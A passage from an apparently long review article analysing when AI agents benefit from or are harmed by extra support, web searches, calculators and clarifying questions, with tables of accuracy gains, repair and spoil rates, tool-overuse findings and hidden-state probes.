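| Household plans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.4 | 9.6 | +1.2 | 41.6 | – | 42.4 | 57.7 |
| Household plans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 20.0 | +6.4 | 51.4 | – | 63.2 | 34.2 |
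| Household plans | GPT-4o-mini | 15.0 | 25.8 | +10.8 | 61.4 | – | 48.6 | 46.3 |

Kiyani and colleagues do not report harm, but the reasoning that gave 11.1% for Qwen's diagnoses in the previous section works whenever every answer is either right or wrong. The accuracy without support counts the cases that the agent got right both times plus those that support spoiled. The accuracy with support counts the cases that it got right both times plus those that support fixed. The change in accuracy is therefore the share helped minus the share harmed, which gives

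harmed = helped − change in accuracy.

For GPT-4o-mini on diagnosis, that is 20.3 − 10.6 = 9.7%. Support spoiled about one diagnosis for every two it fixed. The subtraction doesn't work for household plans, because "helped" there means any improvement in a plan's overlap with a reference plan, while the accuracy columns must measure something else.

Some of the help and harm is probably chance. A language model can get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on another, so a second attempt without support would also have fixed some answers and spoiled others. Kiyani and colleagues report no comparison in which the agent just tried again, so both columns may overstate the effect of support. The change in accuracy avoids this problem because chance fixes and chance losses cancel out on average. However, the table has no error bars, and Qwen's half-point loss on diagnosis could easily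 be noise.

### Why the model and the task must be judged together

Averaged over the three models, support added 12.3 percentage points in diagnosis, 11.9 in database queries and 6.1 in mathematics. The gains varied much more between models in diagnosis, where one model gained 26.7 points and another gained nothing, than in database queries, where every model gained between 8.5 and 14.2 points.

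The models' ranking by gain also changes from task to task. Of the three models, Gemini gained the most in diagnosis and the least in mathematics. Qwen gained nothing in diagnosis but the most in mathematics and database queries. An operator who relied only on a rule such as "clinical findings help" or "Gemini makes good use of support" would often predict the wrong result.

The gain from support can be small because the model makes few errors on its own or because support repairs only a small share of them. Gemini got only 9.2% of the mathematics problems wrong on its own. Support repaired 46% of those errors, a higher share than for either of the other models on this task. Even a perfect helper could have added no more than 9.2 points, so a better helper would do little for Gemini on these problems. Qwen got 62.6% of the diagnoses wrong, but support repaired only 17% of those errors. Qwen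 needs help that it can use, or a different model should make the diagnosis.

| Agent | Diagnosis: wrong answers repaired / right answers spoiled | Database queries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17% / 30% | 60% / 16% | 39% / 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% / 15% | 52% / 9% | 46% / 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 22% | 57% / 12% | 33% / 9% |

The repair rates are similar across models for database queries (52% to 60%) but vary widely for diagnosis (17% to 68%). A likely reason is that a query returns something close to the final answer, while the model still has to interpret a new symptom. The benefit of clinical findings would then depend much more on the model's medical reasoning.

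These rates also affect when an agent should ask. If asking costs nothing, the rule for fallible helpers in the first section gives a confidence threshold for diagnosis of 68 / (68 + 15) = 82% for Gemini and 17 / (17 + 30) = 36% for Qwen. Both receive the same kind of findings, yet if each is 60% sure of its diagnosis, Gemini should look at more findings and Qwen should not. (The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same at every level of confidence, which the study did not test.)

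### True findings that led to worse diagnoses

The harm in diagnosis is surprising because the additional findings are true by construction. They come directly from the patient's record, so a tired doctor or confused patient can't introduce errors.

The findings are also enough to identify the disease in nearly every case. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained a diagnostic program on these artificial patients that named the right disease 99% of the time, after an average of about seven questions. But that program had learned the regularities of this one dataset, which a general model has not. A commercial program built from the medical literature ranked the true disease first for a little over 70% of the patients. Even with the full history of the 79-year-old woman with the collapsed lung, it ranked her disease last of seven, behind several heart conditions. Gemini's 76.5% with support is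 therefore respectable for a model without special training, while Qwen's 36.9% is poor.

An audit that included the same small Qwen model suggests how true findings could mislead it. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed five open models different subsets of each patient's findings and measured how each subset changed the model's preference among candidate diagnoses. Medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and found 11 invalid or based on a shortcut. In some of these, a patient's lack of recent travel made the model favor asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, skin details made it favor influenza or a hernia. When Liao and colleagues removed the skin details from influenza cases, the models often moved closer to the right answer.

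Seeking support lengthens the record, which exposes the model to more such details. This probably explains only part of the harm. In all five models, the misuse of absent findings accounted for no more than 3% of the total strength of the effects, and most of the rest was medically plausible. Qwen may also lack the knowledge to weigh several findings against each other. Given a list of 2 to 20 diagnoses, it chose the right one in 65.8% of the cases in the audit.

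Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, found a related problem in a newer and larger Qwen model, Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave it part of a DDXPlus patient's record and let it make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 105 situations where it asked, they compared the effect of the fact it chose with that of one drawn at random from the rest of the record. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after a chosen fact and 57.1% of the time after a random one. But its diagnoses were no more accurate after a chosen fact (64.8% correct) than after a random one (66.7%). The chosen facts seem to have made the model more willing to make a diagnosis without making it more reliable, though the sample is small and even the difference in how often it made a diagnosis is on the border of statistical significance.

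### Harm in database queries and mathematics

A database engine counts accurately, but if the agent filters on the wrong column, the result answers the wrong question. That result can replace a correct answer that the agent had reached by reading the table. Such replacements are the most likely source of the 5.9% to 9.8% harm in this task.

The wording of the questions may add to the harm. Zhong and colleagues generated random queries, turned them into stilted questions with a template and paid workers to rephrase them. Football teams are not ordinarily "from York College", so the agent has to guess that the question is about teams that drafted a player from there, and that it should count rows. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be reasonable readings of odd questions.

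The queries are also simple. *LLMSQL* (2025) notes that WikiSQL has no joins (which combine tables) and no queries nested inside others. The gains of 8.5 to 14.2 points are therefore evidence about looking up, filtering and counting entries in a single table. An agent working with a company's whole database has more to gain from running queries, since it can't read everything itself, but it can also get them wrong in more ways.

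In mathematics, the procedure itself could make answers worse. The helper sees the problem and the agent's questions but not the agent's work, so it can correct only mistakes that the questions bring up. An agent that is confident in a wrong step won't ask about it. After the helper replies, the agent has to solve the problem again from the beginning without seeing its first solution. Even when the first answer was right, the prompt tells the agent that it got stuck and should not repeat its mistakes. Kiyani and colleagues did not test other procedures, but showing the agent its first solution next to the advice would be an obvious way to lose fewer right answers.

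### Why the household results are hard to read

Kiyani and colleagues judge a plan by how many steps it shares, in the same order, with a reference plan. Suppose the agent's plan for watching television is to walk to the sofa, sit down, switch on the television and watch. This is a good plan if there is a remote control, but switching on the television comes first in the reference plan. The longest sequence the two plans share is therefore three steps (walk to the sofa, sit down, watch), so the agent's plan matches three fifths of the reference.

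People don't agree with each other by this measure either. Puig and colleagues compared plans that different workers had written for the same activity, dividing the length of the shared sequence by the length of the longer plan. The average was 0.40 for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee and 0.04 for cleaning. Other workers checked 100 of these reference plans and rated 28% as missing minor steps and 8% as missing important ones.

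The low accuracy in this task, 8.4% to 15.0% without support, therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten plans would fail in a real home. Kiyani and colleagues also don't define accuracy for plans, so it is unclear what a rise from 15.0% to 25.8% represents.

The high share of helped cases is also doubtful, because any increase in overlap counts, however small. If an agent wrote a second plan without learning anything new, that plan would score higher than the first about half the time, or somewhat less often because of ties. Qwen's 41.6% and Gemini's 51.4% are in the range that luck could produce, and only GPT-4o-mini's 61.4% is clearly above it. The rise in accuracy for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini suggests that the resident's information helped them, but the study provides little evidence of how much.

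### How well the agents chose for themselves

After its first answer, each agent also had to choose whether to seek support. An agent that asks at random in 40% of cases will, on average, ask in 40% of the cases where support would help. An agent that asks equally often but chooses well should ask in a larger share of those cases.

In three of the twelve combinations, the agents did no better than chance. Gemini asked for more findings in 47.1% of all diagnoses and in 47.2% of those where more findings would have helped. Qwen's two figures were also nearly identical for mathematics (28.4% and 28.6%) and for household plans (42.4% and 42.3%). In most of the other combinations, the agents did somewhat better than chance. The largest difference was 20 percentage points, for Gemini on mathematics.

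Even in that result, most of Gemini's requests for help were unnecessary. Out of 1,000 mathematics problems, support would have improved its answer on 42. Gemini asked for help on 654, including 36 of those 42, which is about 18 requests for every improved answer. Qwen asked on 284 problems in 1,000 but missed most of those where support would have improved its answer, asking on only 48 out of 168.

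Gemini asked for help so often partly because of its instructions. The mathematics prompt described asking as worthwhile "if there is any doubt about your work" and instructed the agent to request help if any step felt uncertain. It noted that asking takes time but didn't specify how much that time was worth. But the same prompt produced a support rate of 65.4% for the model that was wrong 9% of the time and 28.4% for the one that was wrong 43% of the time. General encouragement to ask doesn't fix this mismatch, because it can make an agent ask more often without making it better at choosing when to ask.

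More recent models still differ widely in when they ask. Yang and Wu compared the newer Qwen with Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 patients, with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each record visible. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of these 200 situations. Across all 200, Qwen asked for another fact 65% of the time, Gemini 33.5% and GPT 21%. GPT handed the case to a clinician in 25.5% of situations, compared with 1.5% for Gemini. Qwen still asked for more half the time when the whole record was visible, though the prompt did not say that nothing was left. GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, so the comparison is not quite even.

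Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only the options to diagnose or abstain. It diagnosed 52.5% of the situations correctly and 16.0% wrongly. When it could also ask or defer, it diagnosed 39.0% correctly and 15.0% wrongly. For most of the lost diagnoses, it instead handed the case to a clinician or asked for facts that did not exist. Whether this is an improvement depends on how busy the clinician is, but the model did not use the new options mainly on cases it would have got wrong.

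### What the learned scores saved

Kiyani and colleagues then let their algorithm, SOS, make the choice. For each combination, they set its target to the missed-support error that the agent had reached by itself, so that they could compare the methods on the number of calls alone. Using scores learned from the text of the case, SOS made fewer calls than the agent had in all 12 combinations. Using scores that combined such learning with the agent's own estimate, it did so in 11. The paper plots the support rates but doesn't list them, so the size of the reductions is hard to state exactly.

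Gemini's mathematics problems had the most room for reducing requests. With perfect foresight, 36 requests per 1,000 problems would have found as many helpful cases as Gemini found with 654. SOS can't get that low because it explores by making random requests in some cases below the threshold. At a typical setting in these tests, it does so in one in ten of those cases, so even a perfect score would lead to about 130 requests.

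The agent's unadjusted estimate of whether support would help was an unreliable score. It beat the agent's own choices in some combinations of model and task, such as Qwen on household plans, and did much worse in others, such as Qwen on database queries. Kiyani and colleagues plotted Gemini's estimates separately for cases where support helped and cases where it did not. The two groups clustered around the same values for database queries and mathematics and overlapped heavily for diagnosis and household plans, so no threshold could separate them.

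This also explains how a score can do worse than the agent's own choices. With an uninformative score, SOS would have to call for support in 89% of database query cases to match Qwen's 11% missed-support error. Qwen itself called for support in only 76%, so its yes-or-no choices contained some information that its numerical estimates evidently lacked.

It is less clear why the agent's estimate is sometimes a useful starting point for learning. On mathematics with Gemini, the combined score needed fewer calls than the text-only score. Kiyani and colleagues attribute this to an informative initial estimate, but their plots for the same model and task show that the estimate hardly distinguished the helpful cases from the rest. On database queries with Gemini, the estimate was similarly uninformative and the text-only score did better, which fits their explanation.

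The learned scores had some advantages. The main comparison shows the best-performing variant for each combination. Kiyani and colleagues also tuned each score's settings on separate data to minimize the support rate, but did not tune the agents' prompts in a comparable way. They report that a wide range of settings gave similar results, and tuning alone is unlikely to explain savings in all 12 combinations. But where the agent's choices were no better than chance, any score that carried some information would have done better.

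### What the matched targets leave out

Setting SOS's target to match the agent's own error makes the comparison of call counts fair, but the target is often very lenient. In five of the 12 combinations, it allowed SOS to miss more than half of the cases where support would help, and for Qwen on mathematics it allowed 71%. Few operators would choose such a figure, and a stricter target would require more calls. The study therefore shows that SOS can match a poor standard with fewer calls, but it provides much less evidence about how many calls SOS would need to meet a stricter one.

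Kiyani and colleagues also don't report how accurate the final answers were under the policy, but their table can be used to calculate an upper limit. In diagnosis, Gemini could gain 34.1 points from support if it asked in every helpful case and no others. At the matched target it asks in 47.2% of the helpful cases, which limits the gain to 16.1 points, so its accuracy can't exceed 65.9% even if support never spoils an answer. With support in every case, its accuracy was 76.5%. If more findings are easy to get, Gemini should always look at them, even though the policy would save half the requests at this target.

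Selective support has more room to improve results where always asking helps little. By the same calculation, Gemini could reach up to 94.4% in mathematics at the matched target, compared with 92.2% if it always asked. Qwen could reach up to 40.5% in diagnosis, compared with 36.9%. Both limits assume that the policy never uses support when it would turn a right answer into a wrong one, which SOS isn't designed to do.

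The absolute figures will also differ for current models and real helpers. All three agents date from 2024 or 2025, and a stronger model would benefit even less from help with high school mathematics. The database engine was the only helper that worked as it would in practice. A dataset stood in for the patient and the resident, and another language model stood in for the mathematics expert. Unlike people, these stand-ins do not tire of questions, so Gemini's 654 requests per 1,000 problems did not affect the quality of the answers.

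## Web search and calculators: when a tool call helps and when it harms

Researchers can experiment with the same search engines and calculators that agents use in practice, running an agent on each question with and without the tool to measure how much the call helped or hurt. Earlier work had simpler aims. Toolformer (Schick and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model to call tools, and When2Call (Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models avoid calls they shouldn't make. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether each call is necessary, useful and worth the resources it uses.

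### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues ran each model under three conditions: it had no tool, it had to use the tool, or it decided for itself. Every answer received a score between 0 and 1. The first two conditions show what the model should have done in the third:

- The model needs the tool if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level.
- The utility of the tool is the score with it minus the score without it, which can be negative.
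- A call is affordable if its utility is greater than its cost. If the budget covers only K calls, the model should make them on the K questions with the largest positive utility.

Suppose a model gets 60% of its claims about a chemist right from memory and 90% right after a search. The utility of the search is the difference, 0.3. If the model had got 95% right from memory, a search could have added at most 0.05, but a bad one could have lowered accuracy by much more.

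For answers that are simply right or wrong, the indicator g that Kiyani and colleagues use is 1 exactly when the model needs the tool and the tool's utility is positive. Separating need from utility helps because need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

The study covers six open models and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. The models used web search on 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, 500 real user questions (such as "how does walmart 401k match work") and 314 short factual questions (such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea). They used a calculator on 1,319 school word problems with very large numbers, 1,000 multiplications of several numbers and 1,000 squares of numbers with up to 40 digits.

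### Web search on 500 entities

In the first search task, the model writes a paragraph about an entity, such as "National Guards". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then splits the paragraph into claims and checks each one on the web. The score is the share of correct claims.

Wu and colleagues sort scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 and above), and count any answer below 0.9 as needing help. Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored below 0.9 on 350 of the 500 entities. A search moved 154 of those 350 answers (44%) into a higher band, but 48 of the 150 high-scoring answers (32%) fell to a lower one. In total, 290 answers (58%) stayed in the same band with a search.

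Wu and colleagues conclude that searches are often redundant, but the middle band is so wide that many gains aren't counted. An answer's score can rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and stay within the band. A search raised the score on 61% of the entities when every increase is counted, however small.

The table gives the average scores of four of the seven models. The parentheses show the share of entities on which each model searched. The last column shows the result of searching only where, in hindsight, it raised the score.

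| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither searched selectively. GPT-OSS-120B's searches were fairly well targeted, but it searched too little. Its searches raised the score by about 0.36 on average, compared with 0.15 for searching on every entity. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a different search engine, it searched on 79 of the 173 entities where a search would have lifted the answer into a higher band, a missed-support error of 54%. It also searched on 20% of the other entities.

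GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the entities and gained nothing on average. The 0.94 in the last column comes from picking the better of two finished answers, so no real policy can reach it. Better choices may still have added a lot, but some of the gap between 0.94 and GPT-5.5's actual score is probably luck, since GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run. If its scores on the same entity have a standard deviation of 0.15, picking the better of two runs adds about 0.08 even if searching makes no difference.

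### How a search can make an answer worse

Without a search, GPT-OSS-120B answered a question about "Sky Blue" by describing the color, and scored 1. When it searched, the results were about football clubs, so it wrote about Coventry City, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and a women's team in New Jersey, and scored 0.58. Its errors included mixing up the old and new names of Coventry's stadium.

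Part of this harm comes from the scoring, which measures the share of claims that are correct rather than how much the reader learns. A paragraph that calls a color calming contains little that could be false, while a paragraph about football clubs is full of dates and results that could be wrong. Wu and colleagues also had a model grade the answers for completeness and relevance. A search lowered the grades of 11% of the answers with top marks for completeness and 8.5% of those with top marks for relevance, both well below the 32% for factual accuracy.

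Search can also do harm when answers are either right or wrong. On the short factual questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% when it had to search. Search fixed 11% of its answers, so by the calculation in the previous section it must have spoiled 19%. On the same questions, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy doubled from 38% to 76%, as search fixed 41% of its answers and spoiled 3%. Some of GPT-5.5's losses may not be real errors, because the answers to questions such as who is the richest billionaire in China change over time, and a newer answer can be marked wrong.

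On the real user questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored highest when it could choose whether to search. Its average score was 0.53 with no searches, 0.45 when it searched on every question, and 0.57 when it chose, which led it to search on 38% of the questions.

These results apply to a basic kind of search. For the open models, each call returned at most five titles with short excerpts, and the models could not open the pages. An agent that reads whole pages would probably gain more from searching and misread less.

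*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searching usually makes answers to answerable questions more accurate but makes models worse at declining questions that have no answer. Unnecessary searching is more common in reasoning models and in "deep research" systems, which do many searches for one report, and irrelevant results make it worse. Models decline more often when the results include evidence that there is no answer.

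### Why an exact calculator can do harm

Unlike a web search, a calculator doesn't return irrelevant pages, but the model still has to choose the right calculation, format it correctly and use the result. Using an exact tool can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, as with the database queries in the previous section. The table shows accuracy without and with the calculator.

| Model | Word problems | Products | Squares |
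|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% → 75% | 99% → 100% | 81% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% → 64% | 90% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| Gemma3-27B | 59% → 55% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 52% → 28% | 31% → 29% | 0% → 66% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 18% → 2% | 17% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

With the calculator, most models got a nearly perfect score on the products and squares, which require only arithmetic. Unnecessary calls did no harm. GPT-OSS-120B would have got only 10% of the products wrong without the calculator, but it used it for 61% of them and got them all right. When a tool is free, exact and easy to use, the model might as well always call it.

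The word problems also require reasoning. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the model has to work out what to add before the calculator can help. The calculator lowered the accuracy of all six open models on these problems. For Gemma, it corrected 8% of the answers but turned about 12% from right to wrong. Even GPT-5.5 got only 75% right with the calculator, which is low for school mathematics. Some of the expected answers may be questionable, because putting large random numbers into ordinary stories can produce absurd problems.

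Llama3.2-3B could barely use the calculator. On word problems, using it corrected 10 wrong answers and spoiled 219 right ones. On products, it corrected none and spoiled 166. The model got all 1,000 squares wrong with or without the calculator. When the model could choose, it still called the calculator on at least 97% of the problems in every task.

On the squares, Mistral did no better than chance at choosing when to use the calculator. It got none of them right without the calculator, which would have corrected 656 of its answers. It called the calculator on 54% of those 656 and on 59% of the rest.

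### Tool overuse

Several of these models call a tool far more often than they benefit from it. To find out why, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave 16 models 1,319 grade-school math problems, first without tools and then with the option of running Python code. They classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without Python, and as complex otherwise. The models called Python about 0.9 times per simple problem, almost as often as on complex ones. Depending on the group of models, access to Python lowered average accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points on simple problems and raised it by 1.5 to 30 points on complex ones.

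The sorting exaggerates this contrast. Suppose a model solves a problem on exactly half of its attempts. Its recorded accuracy will average 61% if a lucky batch of eight attempts puts the problem among the simple ones, and 31% if an unlucky batch puts it among the complex ones. A second batch would average 50% in both cases, so the simple problems would seem to get worse and the complex ones better even if Python had no effect. Combining all the problems avoids this. Across all of them, access to Python lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 95.3% to 91.5%, so the sorting does not explain the harm for that model.

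Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed most of its attempts at 959 of the 1,319 problems, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B failed most of its attempts at only 85. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the experiment collected or read Claude's answers, which would also inflate Claude's 45-point gain from Python on complex problems.

A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues is more reliable, because it used 1,024 attempts per problem to measure what each model could do alone. Python helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on problems that the model solved alone less than about 80% of the time, and harmed its results on problems it solved more often. Under the rule for fallible helpers in the first section, a break-even point of 80% means that Python fixes wrong answers at four times the rate at which it spoils right ones, assuming calls are free. Yet Qwen3-8B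 made an average of 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time, where Python did harm, and often made none on problems that it almost never solved, where Python helped.

#### Harm without a call

A tool can make answers worse even when the model doesn't call it. With access to Python, GPT-5.2 called it only once for every ten simple problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 4.3 points. The calls alone could explain this drop only if more than 40% of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. More likely, the tool's description in the prompt changed how the model answered.

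*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests models on 500 questions in ten domains, asking each question with and without a related but unnecessary tool. The tool's presence alone can stop a model from answering a question it otherwise gets right. Adding a one-sentence instruction about what the tool is for raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also made models skip some calls they needed.

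#### Training that makes calls free

Zeng and colleagues trace part of the overuse of tools to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of success by only a hundredth of a percent. During such training, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

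They then took 0.05 off the reward for a right answer for each tool call the model made. A right answer with no calls still earned 1, and a wrong answer still earned −1. For a model that is right 80% of the time alone, a call then increases the expected reward only if it raises accuracy by more than about two percentage points. Tool use fell by 67% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy hardly changed.

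Another remedy was to train models on pairs of solutions to the same problem, marking the one with fewer tool calls as better. One 32-billion-parameter model then made 83% fewer calls and was 3 points more accurate. Qwen3-8B made 23% fewer and was 1 point more accurate.

Not every model overuses tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law, including control tasks where tools were available but unnecessary. Most models answered the control tasks directly, but Llama-3.1 models called a tool every time. On these tasks, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 89 percentage points below Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size. Operators should therefore measure overuse in their own model before trying to correct it. It may also help to assess each tool separately. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) rates every call that a coding agent makes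 and reports that tools with no net benefit by these ratings don't make the agent more accurate.

#### Asking the model to call less

Telling a model to use tools sparingly is the simplest way to reduce unnecessary calls, but it also suppresses calls that the model needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 types of task at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for 20 + 20, the capital of France or the output of a one-line program. The hard versions use numbers in the trillions, facts about invented places and events, or programs with many steps. Without tools, six open models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

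When given tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced such calls but also led to fewer correct answers. Qwen3-4B lost about 17 correct answers for every hundred calls it avoided on easy tasks, and about 42 on hard ones. Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked somewhat better for most Qwen models but made the Llama models much worse. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

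### Predicting need from hidden states

While a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to produce its reply. A probe is a small separate classifier that makes predictions from those numbers. To train a probe to predict whether the model needs a tool, researchers first run the model without tools and record where it fails. The probe then learns which hidden states tend to come before failure. It can make its prediction before the model starts writing, and it doesn't change the model.

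A common measure of such a probe is the chance that it ranks a random question that needs the tool above a random one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes that Sun and colleagues trained scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on When2Tool. On the three search tasks in the study by Wu and colleagues, scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 and averaged 0.68 over the six open models.

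The two studies trained their probes differently, but the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Many hard tasks in When2Tool have features a probe can recognize, such as a 12-digit number or an unfamiliar name. Sun and colleagues found scores above 0.83 even within a single level of difficulty, so their probes do more than recognize the level. But each level mixes 15 types of task, and a probe could learn that some types usually need a tool. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such cues. When they trained probes on six existing sets of search questions instead, the scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.84, much closer to what Wu and colleagues found. The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) were also moderately successful, correctly predicting whether a step required a tool in about 75% of cases for a GPT-OSS model and 71% for a Gemma model, where guessing would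 give about 50%.

#### Spending a limited number of calls

Wu and colleagues used their probes to decide how to spend a budget. They first tested whether models could do this themselves when told the price of a call, the total budget of $10,000 and how much they had used. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still went over budget. When the models had to work out how many calls remained, all of them went over.

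An outside program therefore has to enforce the budget. In one version, it allows the model's own calls until the budget runs out. In the other, the probe ranks all the questions by predicted need, and the program allows calls for those at the top. With a budget for calls on 40% of the questions, the probe raised the six open models' average score by about 3 percentage points on both the entities and the short factual questions, and by about 7 points on the products. It brought no average gain on real user questions or word problems.

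The comparison also favors the probe because it ranks all the questions before any tool call, while the model's own calls go to whichever questions come first. An agent that receives questions one at a time can't rank them in advance, so it would need a threshold on the probe's score, like the one in SOS.

#### Acting on the probe

Sun and colleagues used the probe on each task as it came in. If the predicted need for a tool was below a threshold, the program started the model's reply with a sentence stating that it could solve the task directly. Otherwise, the reply started with a sentence stating that it needed a tool. The model could still do the opposite. Averaged over six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The instruction to use tools sparingly saved about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

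Results varied widely around the average. Llama-3.3-70B gained about 5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 10. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also found that, in tests of a Qwen model on When2Tool, accuracy fell significantly on the tasks where its methods suppressed a tool call.

The probe is less clearly necessary on real search questions. On 250 questions that each require two facts, it cut searches from 802 to 404, while accuracy went from 26.0% to 28.8%. But a prompt that made searching mandatory cut searches further, to 367, with 26.0% accuracy, and a difference of about three points on 250 questions could easily be chance. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from stopping repeated searches on the same question, not from identifying questions that needed no search.

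#### Why the information doesn't reach the decision

Models don't make good use of the information in their hidden states about whether they need a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared four models' tool calls with what each model could do alone. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Probes could often predict from the hidden states both whether a model needed a tool and whether it would call one. But just before the reply, the two signals pointed in almost perpendicular directions, so a stronger signal of need did little to make a call more likely.

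*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) suggests that the instructions and tool descriptions around a request create a tendency to call a tool, which the meaning of the request can then suppress. This would explain why some models call tools on easy questions, and why merely having a tool available can change a model's answer.

#### Why utility is harder to predict

A policy that calls tools based on need can lower accuracy. With the 40% budget, Mistral got 51% of word problems right when it chose its own calls, which were few, and 43% when the probe chose them. The probe chose the calculator for problems that Mistral was likely to get wrong, but Mistral used it so badly that the calls caused more errors than they prevented.

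Wu and colleagues therefore also trained probes to predict utility, which is close to the value of support that SOS tries to estimate. Across the three search tasks and six models, these probes averaged 0.63, compared with 0.68 for need. Adding a description of the tool lowered the average to about 0.61. The average gap between need and utility is small, and for GPT-OSS-120B on real user questions, utility was easier to predict than need. But on the entities, the utility probe did worse than the need probe for five of the six models.

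Before a call, a model's hidden states reflect the question but not the tool's reply. Nothing in a question about "Sky Blue" shows that the search results will be about football, and neither does a description of the search engine, which is the same for every question. A policy could learn from experience which kinds of question a tool handles badly, as SOS does from its random calls, or it could look at the search results before deciding whether to use them. The second option still requires a call, but it would let the model keep its first answer when the results are poor.

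## Questions to users and patients: finding the missing fact that matters

An agent could ask a user or patient hundreds of different questions, and most of the answers would change nothing. It therefore has to decide what to ask as well as whether to ask. Poor questions can also mislead a policy that learns from experience, such as SOS. If the questions seldom improve the agent's output, SOS will learn that the person isn't worth asking.

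### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a measure that decision theorists developed in the 1960s:

value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now − cost of asking.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to email a report to Sam. The assistant assigns a 60% chance that the user means Sam Lee and a 40% chance that the user means Sam Ortiz. Sending the report to the right person earns 10 points, sending it to the wrong one earns 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the assistant acts without asking, it should choose Lee, for an expected 6 points.

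The assistant could ask "Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz?" It would then always choose correctly and earn 10 points, so the question is worth 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. It could also ask whether the report is for tomorrow's meeting. Suppose the answer would be yes 70% of the time if the user means Lee and 60% of the time if the user means Ortiz. The chance that the user means Lee is then 64% after a yes and 53% after a no. The assistant would send the report to Lee either way, so its expected utility stays at 6 and this question is worth 6 − 6 − 1 = −1.

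The second question provides some information, but not enough to change the action. Some methods, including the training method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward questions for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal. This works well when different goals call for different actions, but it can favor questions that make no difference to the outcome.

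When an answer removes all doubt, as the answer to "Sam Lee or Sam Ortiz?" does, the formula gives the same decisions as the first section's threshold for a perfect helper.

### Estimating the value with a language model

A real agent doesn't have these probabilities, so Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate them. The model gives each possible intent a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. The agent asks the question with the highest value, or acts if no question has a positive value.

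They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from requests with details removed. They compared the new policy with confidence thresholds, fixed numbers of questions and a prompt to ask when necessary. The new policy matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers picked the best setting for each cost in hindsight. The table shows Gemini's combined scores on the animal and disease games, where a correct animal earns 1 point and a correct disease 10.

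| Cost per question | Value-of-information policy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
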